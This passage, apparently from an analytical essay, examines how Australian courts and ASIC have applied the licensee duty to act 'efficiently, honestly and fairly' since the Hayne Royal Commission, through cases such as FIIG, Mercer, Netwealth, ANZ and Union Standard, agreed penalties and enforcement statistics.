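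The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin concluded that ASIC had not set out exactly what it alleged and had relied too heavily on recent precedents. Those precedents included a 2020 case in which the same bank had admitted breaching the duty. Downes gave them no weight because the parties in those cases had agreed on the facts and their legal effect, so the judge had no disputed point to decide.

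The loss is awkward for the "why not litigate?" approach. Hayne had told ASIC to build each case on a few critical facts. ASIC could point to seven million wrong charges but did not connect them to a particular failure. Later judges have followed Downes's reasoning. In June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia cited her judgment and Derrington's together as authority on the standard, in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Mercer Superannuation (Australia) Limited* (2026).

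### What ASIC has to prove

ASIC has to identify a missing step and show that the omission left the firm's service below a reasonable standard. The duty is mainly about systems, and results count as evidence of how good the systems were. Derrington and Downes came closest to disagreeing on how much results prove. Derrington thought NAB's 1.6 million wrong charges were enough on their own to show that its systems were inadequate, while Downes thought Commonwealth Bank's seven million were not. The facts of the two cases explain much of the difference. NAB's errors came from one weak process that nobody checked, they went undetected for years, and the bank had admitted that it had no means of finding them. Commonwealth Bank's errors had many causes, and it found and fixed them one after another. Derrington's remarks also carry less authority on this point, because ASIC still lost the systems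 claim against NAB.

One error does not breach the duty, and neither do many errors if the firm had reasonable systems. Both judges rejected any requirement of perfection. But a firm is in a weaker position once it knows about an error. In the earlier home loan fee example, the coding mistake alone is probably not a breach. Because the bank ignored its own staff's warning, however, it looks much more like NAB after January 2017, and ASIC can readily say what the bank should have done.

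The judge decides what is fair and reasonable by asking what the public is entitled to expect, and is not bound by the firm's own policies or ASIC's opinion. The expected standard varies with the firm. In the Mercer case, it depended on the trustee's size and resources and on how many people's retirement savings it held. A trustee with a million members should have better compliance systems than a small advice business.

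Judges can decide without expert evidence that a bank should not knowingly take money it isn't owed, or push customers into moving their pensions during a phone call. They cannot easily tell whether a network of banking software was good enough for its time, so ASIC needs a witness who can say what a competent firm would have had in place. It may also need to compare the firm with its peers or with an industry standard. Members of the public may expect a bank to keep data safe, but they have no view on how often it should patch its servers. In the 2022 RI Advice case, Justice Rofe said that technical expertise, not public expectation, should inform the standard for cyber security.

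### Is the phrase too vague to penalise?

Firms have a serious objection to penalties under such a broad duty. People should be able to find out what the law forbids before they face punishment, and a compliance officer designing a fee gets little guidance from the word "fairly". Even Beach accepted that nobody can exhaustively define the boundaries of the phrase. He called the section a disciplinary command because a firm that breached it could lose its licence or face a large penalty. Derrington thought judges should keep those consequences in mind when applying the section.

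The usual reply is that cases give the words content. They have established that errors alone are not enough to breach the duty and that fairness includes the firm's interests, and they have produced examples of conduct that meets the duty and conduct that breaches it. Soljo, Campbell and colleagues, lawyers at Allens, wrote after the Commonwealth Bank decision that judges had taken a "pragmatic approach" to the standard in contested cases. They welcomed this approach, which is significant because their clients include the firms that owe the duty.

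Australian law also punishes people under other broad standards. An employer can commit an offence by failing to keep workers safe so far as is reasonably practicable, though no statute lists every precaution. Businesses use expert advice and industry practice to work out what to do. The comparison works well for competence, because specialists can describe what a careful operator would do about a bank's fee systems, much as they can for a factory's machinery. It works less well for fairness, because specialists may agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether long-standing customers should pay more.

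Downes's demand that ASIC identify the step a firm failed to take gives firms some protection, because a claim that a bank should have checked the fee codes is much easier to answer than a claim that it was generally unfair. But the bank learns which step it allegedly missed only when ASIC sues.

The reply also depends on courts deciding enough contested cases. Allsop warned against turning earlier judges' phrases into rules, so each decision serves more as an example than as a definition, and Downes gave no weight to cases that the parties had agreed rather than contested. The contested cases have also mostly involved obvious wrongs, such as high-pressure selling or taking money without entitlement. A firm can learn from them that it must act quickly once it knows it is overcharging, but very little about whether an open, competently run practice can breach the duty because it is unfair.

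The duty's vagueness is a reason for ASIC to choose its cases carefully and for judges to set low penalties where a firm made a reasonable guess about an unsettled point, but it is a weak reason for having no penalty at all. NAB, for example, could not plausibly have claimed to need a clearer statute to know it should stop charging fees it was not owed.

### Hayne's norms and the proposed rewording

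Hayne wanted the statutes to state principles such as his six norms more plainly. He recommended that Parliament remove, as far as possible, exceptions and qualifications to generally applicable rules of conduct (Recommendation 7.3), and that legislation state which fundamental norms its detailed rules are meant to serve (Recommendation 7.4).

Hayne thought that detailed rules with many exceptions encourage firms to look for ways around them. If the statute states the norm, a judge can use it to interpret an unclear rule, and a manager may find it harder to argue that a practice is lawful because no rule mentions it. Hayne did not ask Parliament to replace the general duty with the six norms. The norms would not have settled the dispute over the duty's wording, because "act fairly" requires as much judgment as the word "fairly" in the duty.

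Partly in response to Hayne, the government asked the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) in 2020 to simplify financial services law. In an interim report the following year, the ALRC proposed rewording the duty by putting "efficiently", "honestly" and "fairly" in separate paragraphs, replacing "efficiently" with "professionally", and adding a note with examples of unfair conduct.

Separate paragraphs would have settled the main dispute in O'Bryan's favour. ASIC could have won by proving unfairness alone, even if the firm had been efficient. Replacing "efficiently" with "professionally" would have brought the text closer to how judges already read it, whereas an ordinary reader might think "efficiently" refers to speed and cost. The note would have reduced the vagueness, because Parliament could have used it to give examples that firms otherwise get only when a case goes to judgment.

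The proposal also had drawbacks. A firm might have faced three contraventions for one piece of conduct, the kind of overlap that troubled Derrington. Litigants would have argued over whether "professionally" meant something new, and decisions on the old phrase would have become less reliable guides. A list of examples may also lead firms to treat anything not on it as permitted, a habit Hayne wanted to discourage. On balance the separation seems worth having, because it would make clear to firms and ASIC whether unfairness alone is enough. Parliament is better placed to answer that question than a trial judge.

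Parliament has acted on some of this. It attached the penalty to the duty in 2019. In December 2020 it ended an exemption for handling insurance claims, so insurers now owe the general duty when they decide whether to pay. Recommendation 7.3 called for this sort of change. The same reforms tightened the rules on reporting breaches. But Parliament has not enacted Hayne's norms as a general statement of principle or reworded the duty. When McEvoy decided the Netwealth case in August 2026, he applied the three adverbs unchanged and read them as Young had in 1988.

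## Penalties agreed by the parties and approved by a court

Netwealth admitted that it had breached the general duty, so McEvoy did not have to resolve any dispute about its meaning. Several of ASIC's recent cases have ended similarly. ASIC and firms negotiate as they did before the Commission, but they now take the result to a judge, who can reject it.

### How an agreed penalty works

An agreed penalty is a sum that the regulator and the firm jointly propose to a court after the firm has admitted breaking particular provisions. They may agree before ASIC sues or just before trial. They file a statement of agreed facts and admissions instead of calling witnesses, along with joint submissions on the law and draft orders. The judge decides whether the facts amount to a breach and whether the proposed orders are appropriate. In the FIIG case, Justice Derrington made the orders at the hearing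 on 9 February 2026 and published his reasons four days later.

When a firm agrees to a penalty, its lawyers stop challenging ASIC's evidence and its reading of the law, which they would dispute at a trial. The firm admits that it breached a named section, the court declares the breach publicly, and the money goes to the state. In an enforceable undertaking, by contrast, a firm often acknowledged only that ASIC had "concerns". The court's orders also bind the firm at once, whereas ASIC has to go to court before it can enforce a broken undertaking. FIIG's orders came with a warning that disobedience could lead to imprisonment or the seizure of property.

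### The High Court's 2015 ruling

Australian judges had accepted agreed penalties since at least the 1990s, but in May 2015 three judges of the Federal Court ruled that they could not. A building industry regulator and two unions had agreed on penalties of $105,000 and $45,000 for unlawful industrial action. In 2014, the High Court had held in *Barbaro*, a criminal case, that prosecutors should not suggest a range of sentences to the judge. The Federal Court judges thought the same rule applied to civil penalties. The regulator, the unions and the federal government all wanted the agreed orders, so the court had to bring in separate barristers to argue against the orders.

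The High Court reversed the decision that December. French, Kiefel and colleagues (2015), in *Commonwealth of Australia v Director, Fair Work Building Industry Inspectorate*, held that a court may receive an agreed sum and impose it if appropriate. They treated a regulator seeking a civil penalty as a civil litigant that has already weighed compensation, prevention and deterrence in choosing what to ask for. They also saw a public benefit in predictable outcomes, because settlements free judges and investigators for other work. The Australian Government Solicitor's *High Court finds that Barbaro does not apply to civil penalty proceedings* (2015) described the ruling as affirming what regulators and courts had done before.

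The judge need not think the agreed sum is the best one, because a range of penalties may be appropriate for the same conduct. But judges must "reject any agreed penalty submission if not satisfied that what is proposed is appropriate", as quoted in Mondaq's *High Court restores the status quo concerning agreed civil penalties*. Beach (2025), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Australia and New Zealand Banking Group*, repeated a warning from a 2021 case against Volkswagen that an agreed penalty is probably a compromise, so the judge must watch for a regulator that has been "too pragmatic" in settling. Hayne had much the same worry about ASIC.

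### What FIIG admitted

FIIG held between about $3 billion and $3.7 billion of its clients' assets, along with their passport details, tax file numbers and bank account details. In its standard contract, it promised them "computer systems which are secure". After the May 2023 attack, screenshots of two documents containing client information appeared on the dark web.

According to the agreed facts, besides its insecure passwords and unwatched alerts, FIIG had no adequate plan for responding to an attack until about January 2023. It never scanned its network for weaknesses during the four years and three months the case covered, and had outside testers try to break in only once, in about February 2023. Its firewalls let internal computers make almost any kind of connection to the internet. It left a known flaw called EternalBlue unpatched for nearly four years. Its training on cyber risks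 consisted of telling new staff that it had security policies and sending everyone two emails about phishing.

These gaps supported all three admitted breaches of section 912A. FIIG accepted that the general duty required it to protect its clients from cyber risks. On resources, it employed between nine and 14 IT staff, but they had neither the expertise nor the time for security work, and FIIG had not budgeted enough to hire people who did. Under paragraph (h), on risk management, the parties agreed that FIIG's defences were inadequate and that it had not carried out its own written controls. They also agreed that the court's declaration on that paragraph should mention only the failure to carry out the controls, and Derrington made it in those terms.

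The parties also agreed on what FIIG should have done, including fixing critical flaws within 30 days of a patch's release, reviewing staff access every quarter and testing the network's defences every year. These measures are not a legal standard, though another licensee might sensibly use them as a checklist. FIIG no longer had any reason to dispute them. Derrington said only that the appropriate level of security could be inferred from the agreed failings, and did not decide that a firm breaks the law by taking 40 days to install a critical patch.

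### How the $2.5 million was justified

The parties proposed $2.5 million, and Derrington had to decide whether that was enough to deter FIIG and other firms. The overlap between the three contraventions ruled out a penalty near the $41.25 million maximum. FIIG had known about the risks throughout, which made the contraventions more serious, but it had no record of earlier ones.

The parties agreed only that better defences would have increased FIIG's chance of detecting the attack and protecting some or all of the data. The known financial loss was mainly the $1.5 million or so that FIIG spent on putting things right. Derrington thought there was less need for a higher penalty because FIIG had borne this cost itself. That is a little generous, since he also accepted that the harm to clients could be significant and that nobody could quantify it.

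He reasoned that the $2.5 million penalty would deter FIIG because it was about 20% of the firm's net assets and 8% of its annual turnover. He thought it would also deter other firms because it was more than twice the roughly $1.2 million that adequate security would have cost FIIG over the whole period.

The second comparison is weaker than it looks because a firm with poor security may never be attacked, and ASIC may never sue it. A firm that could save $1.2 million and feared only a $2.5 million penalty would expect to save money on average if it put its chance of being penalised below 48%. Adding FIIG's remediation costs and the $500,000 it paid towards ASIC's legal costs raises the total to $4.5 million and lowers the break-even chance to about 27%. A board would also worry about losing clients, so the penalty may well be large enough to deter. But the judgment does not establish that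 it is, because it does not consider how likely a penalty is.

The orders also required FIIG to hire an independent expert, with ASIC's approval, and to fix any shortcomings the expert found. FIIG's chief executive must then attest that the company has done so. ASIC used to obtain programmes like this through undertakings, but in this case it obtained one as well as a penalty and a public finding.

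### RI Advice: a declaration without a penalty

Four years earlier, a similar case had ended without a penalty. RI Advice allowed independently owned financial advice practices to work under its licence. Between June 2014 and May 2020, those practices suffered nine cyber security incidents. In the worst, an intruder had access to one practice's server for several months and compromised the personal information of several thousand clients. Some of the practices had no up-to-date antivirus software, and staff shared passwords.

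ASIC sued RI Advice in August 2020 and sought a penalty. Its statement of claim eventually ran to more than 250 pages. The trial was due to start on 4 April 2022, but the parties settled first. Rofe (2022), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v RI Advice Group Pty Ltd*, declared that the company had breached the general duty and the risk management duty between May 2018 and August 2021. RI Advice had to engage a cyber security expert and pay $750,000 towards ASIC's costs. The court dismissed the rest of the case, including the claim for a penalty.

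The date of the conduct explains little of the difference between RI Advice and FIIG. Nearly three-quarters of the period in the RI Advice declaration fell after penalties became available in March 2019. But the declaration covered only the duties, not the penalty provision, subsection 912A(5A). RI Advice's later conduct was also easier to defend. Under a new owner, it had hired outside firms to investigate its failures and had improved security at most of its practices. For this later period, it admitted that the work had taken too long.

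The case was the first in Australia to consider whether poor management of cyber risk could breach a licensee's general obligations, according to LSJ's *Application of s 912A(1) Corporations Act and cybersecurity obligations*. The law firm Baker McKenzie expected courts to rely on expert evidence in later cases, but in the FIIG case the parties agreed on a list of missing measures, so there was no need for a contest between experts.

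### Mercer and the limits of the duty

The Mercer case arose from a reform that Hayne prompted. Since October 2021, licensees have had to tell ASIC about any investigation into a possible significant breach that lasts more than 30 days, even if they eventually find no breach. Parliament wanted ASIC to know about slow investigations while they were under way.

Mercer Superannuation, a trustee with about a million members, could not reliably tell when the 30 days were up, because its incident database had no field for the date an investigation began. For 13 months its staff also wrongly believed that the 30 days started only when an internal panel assessed the incident. Its auditors at Deloitte had repeatedly raised concerns about incidents that stayed open for more than 30 days without a report to ASIC. Mercer admitted failing to report seven investigations at all and reporting an eighth late.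 It also admitted that three of its updates to ASIC on the eighth were misleading. In one, it said it did not know whether the problem had affected any clients, although its records showed that it had already compensated 231 of them.

The parties first proposed a single penalty of $10.3 million. Justice Button of the Federal Court of Australia asked them to divide it, and they allotted about $4.1 million to the general duty, $5.3 million to the missing and late reports, and $937,500 to the misleading updates. She wrote that she might have set the last figure somewhat higher if the parties had not agreed on it, but she accepted it because it was within the appropriate range.

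Button also questioned whether the general duty applied. It requires licensees to provide *financial services* efficiently, honestly and fairly, and most earlier cases about poor systems had involved some direct connection with customers. Mercer's failure was in its reporting to the regulator. Both parties wanted her to find that the duty applied. After asking for further submissions, she did so, partly because running a pension fund is itself a financial service and reporting to ASIC is one of the obligations that come with it. The decision extends the duty well into a firm's back-office work.

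### Netwealth's repayment

Netwealth's two trustee companies offered their members investments in First Guardian, a group of funds with a short track record and assets that were hard to sell. The trustees did not make enough enquiries to understand the risks, yet let members put in almost all their savings. First Guardian froze withdrawals in May 2024, when Netwealth's members still had about $100.6 million invested.

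In December 2025 Netwealth gave ASIC an enforceable undertaking to compensate these members, and ASIC began its court case the same day. Netwealth paid $100.7 million to 1,080 people, which covered the capital they had put in but not the earnings they might have made elsewhere. In August 2026 the Federal Court of Australia declared that both companies had breached the general duty. ASIC did not ask for a penalty, citing the prompt repayment, the companies' early co-operation and the public interest in returning retirement savings quickly. Justice McEvoy did not consider whether a penalty would have been appropriate, because he agreed with an earlier judge that the question does not arise unless ASIC asks for one.

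This outcome only partly follows Hayne's advice. ASIC obtained the admissions that older undertakings had often lacked, and it publicly explained its choice. But Hayne had also said that ASIC should not bargain over breaches to get customers repaid, and here repayment was one of the main reasons for not seeking a penalty. Members who recovered their capital within months may reasonably prefer that result. However, it gives other trustees less reason to make proper enquiries before a fund collapses, although the prospect of repaying $100 million is still a substantial deterrent.

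### The judge who raised ANZ's penalty

In the ANZ case, the judge changed the agreed sum. The government's debt office had appointed ANZ in April 2023 to manage interest-rate risk during a sale of Treasury bonds. The bank needed to sell bond futures to protect itself, but heavy selling at the wrong moment could lower the price the government received. ANZ had promised to limit its effect on the market and to be open about its trading. Instead, it sold heavily just before and during the call that set the price, without telling the office beforehand. It admitted this was unconscionable.

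For almost two years, ANZ had also given the office inaccurate figures for its trading in government bonds, overstating its turnover for 2021–22 by 41%. The office used such figures when it chose banks for this kind of work.

The parties proposed penalties totalling $125 million. Beach accepted $85 million for the bond sale but raised the penalty for the false figures from $30 million to $40 million, bringing the total to $135 million, because he took a more serious view of that conduct than the parties did. The figures had probably deceived the office for a long time, although ANZ had not intended this. The errors were very large, and all but one favoured the bank. ANZ had also deliberately included certain internal trades without being open about it. Beach thought it did not matter that nobody could prove a direct loss, because the office depends on accurate information. He imposed another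 $115 million in three cases about ANZ's retail customers, heard at the same time.

Only $13 million of the $135 million was for breaching the general duty and two related licence duties to supervise and train staff. Nearly all the rest was for unconscionable conduct and false representations. In this case the general duty added relatively little to what ASIC could have obtained under more specific rules.

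It is uncertain whether the total will deter ANZ. The bank made $6.6 billion after tax in the year to September 2024, so $135 million is about a week's profit. Courts had already ordered it to pay $75.9 million in seven other cases between 2017 and 2023. Some of those orders came too late to affect its conduct in the bond case, and Beach gave the earlier cases limited weight. Even so, they give little support to the view that public penalties change how a large bank behaves.

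### Does this answer Hayne's objections?

Hayne complained that firms settled without admitting a breach and that the public learned too little about what they had done. Agreed penalties largely address both complaints. For example, FIIG cannot claim, as the insurer AAI could, that it paid only to satisfy its regulator, and the public can read how Mercer lost track of its investigations.

The firm still helps to write the account. McEvoy said he drew extensively on the parties' joint submissions for his reasons in the Netwealth case. This is much better than letting a bank draft ASIC's media release, because the firm has to admit the facts and the judge can question them. But if ASIC and the firm agree to leave something out, the judge may never know.

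Judges have real control over the size of a penalty, as Beach and Button showed, but much less over what ASIC alleges. ASIC dropped its claim for a penalty against RI Advice and did not seek one against Netwealth. It first accused Mercer of knowingly or recklessly misleading it, then settled for an admission that Mercer had not taken all reasonable steps to get its reports right. ASIC may have had good reasons, such as weak evidence of what Mercer's staff knew, but these decisions can matter more than the size of the penalty, and ASIC makes them before the judge sees the agreement. Hayne's concern about a regulator that prefers to settle therefore applies to agreed penalties too, though with less force.

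Agreed penalties do least to clarify the law. In one settled case, Derrington cited another, RI Advice, as authority that weak cyber security can breach the general duty. Beach used the ANZ case to defend the compound reading of "efficiently, honestly and fairly", but ANZ had already admitted its breaches and the outcome did not depend on the point. A firm that contests a case can argue that nobody opposed these rulings, and Downes gave such precedents no weight in the Commonwealth Bank case.

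ASIC cannot solve this problem just by suing, because the firm can still admit the breach. Firms have good reason to do so when they expect to lose, since courts reduce penalties for co-operation. The cases that firms contest will therefore tend to be those they think they have a reasonable chance of winning, and ASIC will have to accept some defeats if it wants judges to settle what the duty means.

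## What ASIC and APRA did after 2018

After adopting "why not litigate?" in October 2018, ASIC first changed its own organisation. In 2019 it set up the Office of Enforcement, which centralised decisions about suing. In August 2019, Hughes said the office would apply the rule consistently, follow uniform procedures and staff priority cases adequately. Crennan chaired the committee overseeing the office. ASIC was also using its extra $404 million to hire analysts, investigators and lawyers.

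Hughes reported that ASIC's investigations increased by 20% between July 2018 and June 2019. Investigations involving the six largest financial firms rose by 51%, and those into wealth management by 216%. ASIC was therefore paying more attention to the large firms that Hayne thought it had treated too gently, although an investigation may end in a settlement or no action.

Court cases took longer. By August 2019 ASIC had sued over one of the 13 matters the Commission had referred to it and two of the 30 case studies it was pursuing. It had sent two more case studies to the federal prosecutor. ASIC had just sued NAB for accepting loan documents from unlicensed "introducers", who brought the bank customers, and in 2020 the Federal Court ordered NAB to pay $15 million.

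### Two early defeats

ASIC lost two prominent cases in mid-2019. It had begun the first, against Kobelt, years before Hayne was appointed. Kobelt ran a general store in the South Australian outback, and most of his credit customers were Anangu people from the nearby APY Lands. Under a practice called "book-up", they left him their bank cards and PINs, and he withdrew money from their accounts when their wages or welfare payments arrived. ASIC argued that this was unconscionable because it tied poor customers with little financial experience to one shop.

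The High Court rejected the claim by four judges to three. The majority thought the customers understood and chose the arrangement, and that it had some advantages for them, such as food on credit between paydays. The dissenting judges gave more weight to the customers' vulnerability and dependence on the store. Because the judges were so evenly divided, ASIC could reasonably say the point had been worth testing. Hughes said ASIC would work with the government and others on the aspects of book-up it still thought unacceptable.

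The second case, against Westpac, did more damage because it concerned how a major bank approved home loans. The credit statute requires a lender to assess whether a loan is unsuitable for the borrower. Westpac's automated system had used a household spending benchmark to estimate applicants' living costs, even though the applicants had declared their actual expenses. ASIC argued that this was not a proper assessment.

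ASIC and Westpac had agreed on a $35 million penalty in 2018, but Justice Perram refused to approve it because they had not made clear what Westpac had done to break the law. After a contested hearing, he dismissed the case in August 2019. He reasoned that the statute let lenders choose their method of assessment, and that a borrower's current spending may be a poor guide to what they can afford. His example was a borrower who dines on Wagyu beef and fine shiraz but can eat more cheaply to pay for a house. The Full Federal Court upheld the decision two to one in June 2020, and ASIC did not appeal further.

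If Perram had approved the settlement, Westpac would have paid $35 million for conduct that ASIC could not prove was unlawful. The case therefore supports Hayne's view that a court should decide disputed questions of law, although the result was awkward for ASIC, which was trying to prove that it could litigate. The ruling gave banks clarity about their lending checks, but it also let critics of ASIC's new approach point to an expensive case that had failed. In September 2020 the government proposed exempting banks from most of the responsible-lending rules, arguing that the rules slowed lending during the pandemic, but Parliament never passed the bill.

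### ASIC drops the slogan

In August 2021 the Treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, sent ASIC a new Statement of Expectations, which sets out a government's priorities for an independent agency. He wanted ASIC to support the recovery from the pandemic and limit the burden of regulation on business. Joseph Longo had become ASIC's chair that June. He had run its enforcement work in the late 1990s and later worked for Deutsche Bank. Under him, ASIC stopped using "why not litigate?" and emphasised that it would choose from its full range of tools.

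Besides facing political pressure, ASIC had lost Shipton and Crennan, who had championed the rule in public and left after a dispute over relocation costs that ASIC had paid for them. ASIC's leaders had also spent much of 2019 explaining that the phrase did not mean "litigate everything", so it may not have been worth keeping. But once ASIC dropped it, officials no longer had a public rule that obliged them to justify a settlement, and "the full range of tools" can describe almost any choice.

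The government cannot use a Statement of Expectations to direct which firms ASIC sues, and ASIC kept litigating. Longo said that courts had imposed almost $190 million in civil penalties and fines in 2022–23 (Ford, 2023, *ASIC notes strong enforcement focus in annual report*). The next year civil penalties fell to about half that amount, but new investigations rose from 134 to 168 (Siljic, 2024, *Unpacking corporate regulator’s FY24 enforcement action*). Large cases take years, so a retreat in 2021 might not reduce penalties until much later.

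### The Senate inquiry

In July 2024, after an inquiry of about 20 months, the Senate Economics References Committee found that ASIC had "comprehensively failed" to fulfil its remit. The committee, chaired by the opposition senator Andrew Bragg, said ASIC was slow and secretive and acted on too few of the misconduct reports it received. It thought ASIC had too many responsibilities and proposed separating the regulation of companies from the regulation of financial conduct.

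Hayne had asked why ASIC settled the cases it took up, while the senators on the committee were also troubled by the cases it never took up. The "why not litigate?" rule does little about that second problem, because ASIC applies it only after gathering enough evidence to believe that somebody broke the law. An agency can follow the rule and still ignore most of the complaints it receives. Ignoring some is unavoidable, since many are trivial, mistaken or outside ASIC's powers.

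The Labor government kept ASIC as a single regulator. According to Mondaq's *Funds Update* (2026), ASIC's August 2026 corporate plan still covers both company accounts and superannuation. Even so, ASIC started 252 investigations in the year after the committee reported, up from 168. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny may have helped, but some of the investigations were probably already being planned.

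### APRA's defeat and its return to supervision

APRA had its own setback in September 2019, in its case against companies and people associated with IOOF. The case, which APRA had begun in December 2018, was the first major test of its promise to be "constructively tough", made in April 2019 after its enforcement review.

APRA alleged that two IOOF trustees had breached their duties to pension fund members. The trustees had used a reserve held within the fund to pay some of the compensation for administrative errors that cost members money. APRA argued that this in effect made members pay for other people's mistakes, and it asked the court to disqualify five directors and executives. In *APRA v Kelaher*, named after IOOF's managing director, Justice Jagot of the Federal Court dismissed the whole case. She did not accept that the companies' own documents, on which APRA had largely relied,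 proved the alleged breaches. APRA did not appeal.

APRA had told Hayne it feared this kind of defeat. It had failed to link what went wrong to a breach of duty, as ASIC would three years later in its case against Commonwealth Bank. A regulator that rarely goes to court gets little practice at making that link.

Two legal changes then altered who brought such cases. In April 2019 Parliament attached civil penalties to the trustee duties in section 52, which removed APRA's main legal excuse for not enforcing them. From January 2021 it gave ASIC the broader role in superannuation that Hayne had recommended. ASIC has since brought the prominent cases against trustees, including those against Mercer and Netwealth. It had nine civil superannuation cases under way in January 2026, according to its *Summary of enforcement outcomes* for the second half of 2025.

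APRA's best-known measures against large banks since then have not involved a trial. It made Westpac hold an extra $1 billion of capital and accepted an enforceable undertaking from the bank in 2020. It imposed the same total on ANZ in 2025, again with an undertaking. Unlike a fine, the extra capital stays with the bank, but holding it can still be expensive. If shareholders' capital costs a bank six percentage points a year more than the borrowing it replaces, an extra $1 billion costs $60 million a year.

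Other banks can learn from these measures because APRA announces them, whereas its supervision is private. APRA can also lift the measures once the bank has fixed the problem, which gives managers a reason to act quickly. But no judge decides whether the bank broke the law. APRA has become more willing to use formal powers, but it still does not litigate regularly.

### Record penalties from fewer new cases

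ASIC's penalties have grown substantially. ASIC (2026) reported $349.8 million in court-ordered civil penalties for July to December 2025, its highest total for any six months. In July 2026, ASIC (2026) put the total for the financial year at $830 million.

The table shows that year and the two before it. The earlier figures come from Siljic, from ASIC's annual report (2025) and from Finance Magnates' *ASIC Removes Nearly 7,000 Scam Sites as Enforcement Actions Jump 50%*.

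| Financial year | New investigations | New civil proceedings | Civil penalties ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 168 | 32 | $90.8 million |
| 2024–25 | 252 | 38 | $104.1 million |
| 2025–26 | More than 250 | 32 | $830 million |

Penalties rose eightfold in the last year while the number of new civil cases fell. Mallesons' *ASIC on a roll* noted that ASIC filed 53% more civil cases in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier. That is accurate, but the earlier period was quiet. ASIC started about 15 civil cases in the second half of 2024, then 23 in each of the next two half-years. Subtracting the 23 cases started in the second half of 2025 from the annual total leaves only nine for January to June 2026. This may not be the start of a decline, because half-yearly counts vary a lot and one case can have many defendants. Still, the record penalties are poor evidence of how often ASIC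 now sues.

The totals are also a poor guide to the current leadership. Sarah Court, previously a deputy chair, became ASIC's chair on 1 June 2026. Prihartono (2026), in *ASIC Watch*, an article for investors, described a "litigation-led enforcement super-cycle" and linked the record penalties to a change of philosophy under Court. But the largest penalty of her first month came from a case ASIC filed in December 2020, when it still used "why not litigate?" and neither she nor Longo had joined its leadership.

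Two groups of companies account for two-thirds of the 2025–26 total. Courts ordered ANZ to pay $250 million and the Union Standard group $300.2 million. Without them the total is about $280 million, still more than two and a half times the whole of the previous year. Other large penalties in ASIC's list include:

- $35 million for Macquarie Securities, which misreported millions of short sales;
- $33.5 million for the operator of Snaffle, which overcharged customers on credit contracts;
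- $26 million for Westpac, over its handling of customers in financial hardship;
- $23.5 million for the pension fund Cbus, over death benefits and insurance claims.

ASIC also lists $35 million for HSBC's failures to protect customers from scams, although in an earlier media release it described that sum as a penalty it was seeking.

### How much was for the general duty

ASIC's published figures do not separate the general duty from other laws. Its summary of outcomes sorts cases by subject, such as credit or superannuation, and one case may involve many provisions. Some judgments do separate the penalties. The general duty accounted for $8 million of the Union Standard penalties and about $4.1 million of Mercer's. ANZ's $13 million and FIIG's $2.5 million each covered the general duty and two related licence duties.

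These sums come to $27.6 million, or about 3% of the penalties ordered in 2025–26. The share could be higher, because other judgments in the total may include penalties for breaching the general duty that are not itemised in ASIC's announcements. Still, in the two largest matters, most of the money that can be attributed to a provision was for unconscionable conduct, false statements and other specific wrongs. The penalty that Parliament added in 2019 has made the general duty worth suing over, but it did not produce the record total.

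### The Union Standard case

Union Standard sold contracts for difference, in which a customer bets on the price of something, such as a currency or a share index, without owning it. Customers could bet far more than they had deposited, so a small price movement could wipe out their deposit. Two other companies, EuropeFX and TradeFred, sold the same products under Union Standard's licence. Their customers lost more than $83 million, according to ASIC (2026).

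The companies profited from their customers' losses. Wigney (2026), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Union Standard International Group Pty Ltd*, described how EuropeFX attracted inexperienced people with online promotions that included false celebrity endorsements. Staff at a call centre in Israel then telephoned them. The staff often gave personal advice almost immediately after reading out a disclaimer that they could not. They earned commission on customers' deposits, so they pressed people to deposit more, sometimes from borrowed money or retirement savings.

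Union Standard separately breached the general duty by seeking customers in China, where it was illegal for them to trade its products, without taking reasonable steps to warn them that they might be breaking the law. The $8 million penalty was about three-quarters of the $10.5 million maximum. In his earlier judgment on liability, Wigney had held that the duty can cover services sold to customers overseas, as FX News Group's *Australia court* reports. That ruling could affect solvent Australian firms that sell abroad.

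The $300.2 million total is less impressive than it looks because $287 million of it punishes the same conduct twice. Wigney ordered EuropeFX and TradeFred to pay $143.5 million between them, then ordered Union Standard to pay the same amount for the same conduct because the two companies had acted as its agents. The remaining $13.2 million was for Union Standard's own dealings with customers. It was still sensible to penalise Union Standard, the licence holder, because it knew what the companies were doing and did little to stop it.

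There was also little argument about the size of the penalties. Union Standard and TradeFred were insolvent, and their liquidators accepted whatever the court might order. Wigney adopted the amounts ASIC proposed for these two companies, which made up nearly two-thirds of the $300.2 million total. EuropeFX argued for about $40 million instead of $114.1 million, and lost.

Most of this money will probably never be collected. Wigney wrote that TradeFred's largest penalty "will almost certainly not be paid". *USGFX Administrator Receives AU$357 Million in Creditors Claims* (Shome, 2022) reported claims of about $357 million against Union Standard, which had roughly $8 million in available funds, or a little over two cents for each dollar claimed. FX News Group repeated those figures after the court had ruled on liability in December 2024. EuropeFX earned nearly $42 million in the seven months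 to January 2020, but it had made very large payments to its holding company and other businesses overseas. Wigney doubted that ordering it to refund customers would achieve much.

If the government collects none of the Union Standard money, it can receive at most about $530 million of the year's penalties, still five times the total ordered in the previous year. ASIC reports the penalties courts order, not the amounts firms pay, and appeals can change the penalties.

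Wigney imposed the penalties mainly to deter others. The penalties may deter a licensed firm with assets in Australia, which can now see what a court will do if it lets its agents cheat people. They are less likely to deter someone who runs such a scheme from abroad through a company whose assets can be removed before judgment. ASIC probably did more to protect these companies' customers when it obtained orders restraining the companies' assets in December 2019 and suspended Union Standard's licence in July 2020, six years before the penalties.

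### Where ASIC still negotiates

Most of the money ASIC recovers for customers still comes from agreements with firms. ASIC reported that its work in the second half of 2025 would return $583 million to Australians, none of it from court-ordered penalties. Macquarie promised $321 million of this, and Netwealth $101 million, in enforceable undertakings over failed investment funds. The remaining $161 million was bank fees refunded to low-income customers after an ASIC review.

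Much of ASIC's work also stays out of court when measured by the number of outcomes. In those six months, it recorded outcomes against 119 people and firms in financial services. Of these, 66 were administrative, such as bans, 48 were civil and five were criminal. Almost all the outcomes over financial advice were administrative. This is roughly how the enforcement pyramid is meant to look. Serious breaches by large firms, which were Hayne's concern, now reach court much more often than they did before 2018.

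ASIC has also moved closer to Hayne's advice to use infringement notices mainly for simple failures. Over about a year it issued 27 notices totalling more than $5 million to companies that had allegedly filed their accounts late, according to Mondaq's *ASIC’s Financial Reporting Blitz*. Four companies in the Canva software group received notices for $198,000 each, more than four times what the insurer AAI had paid in total.

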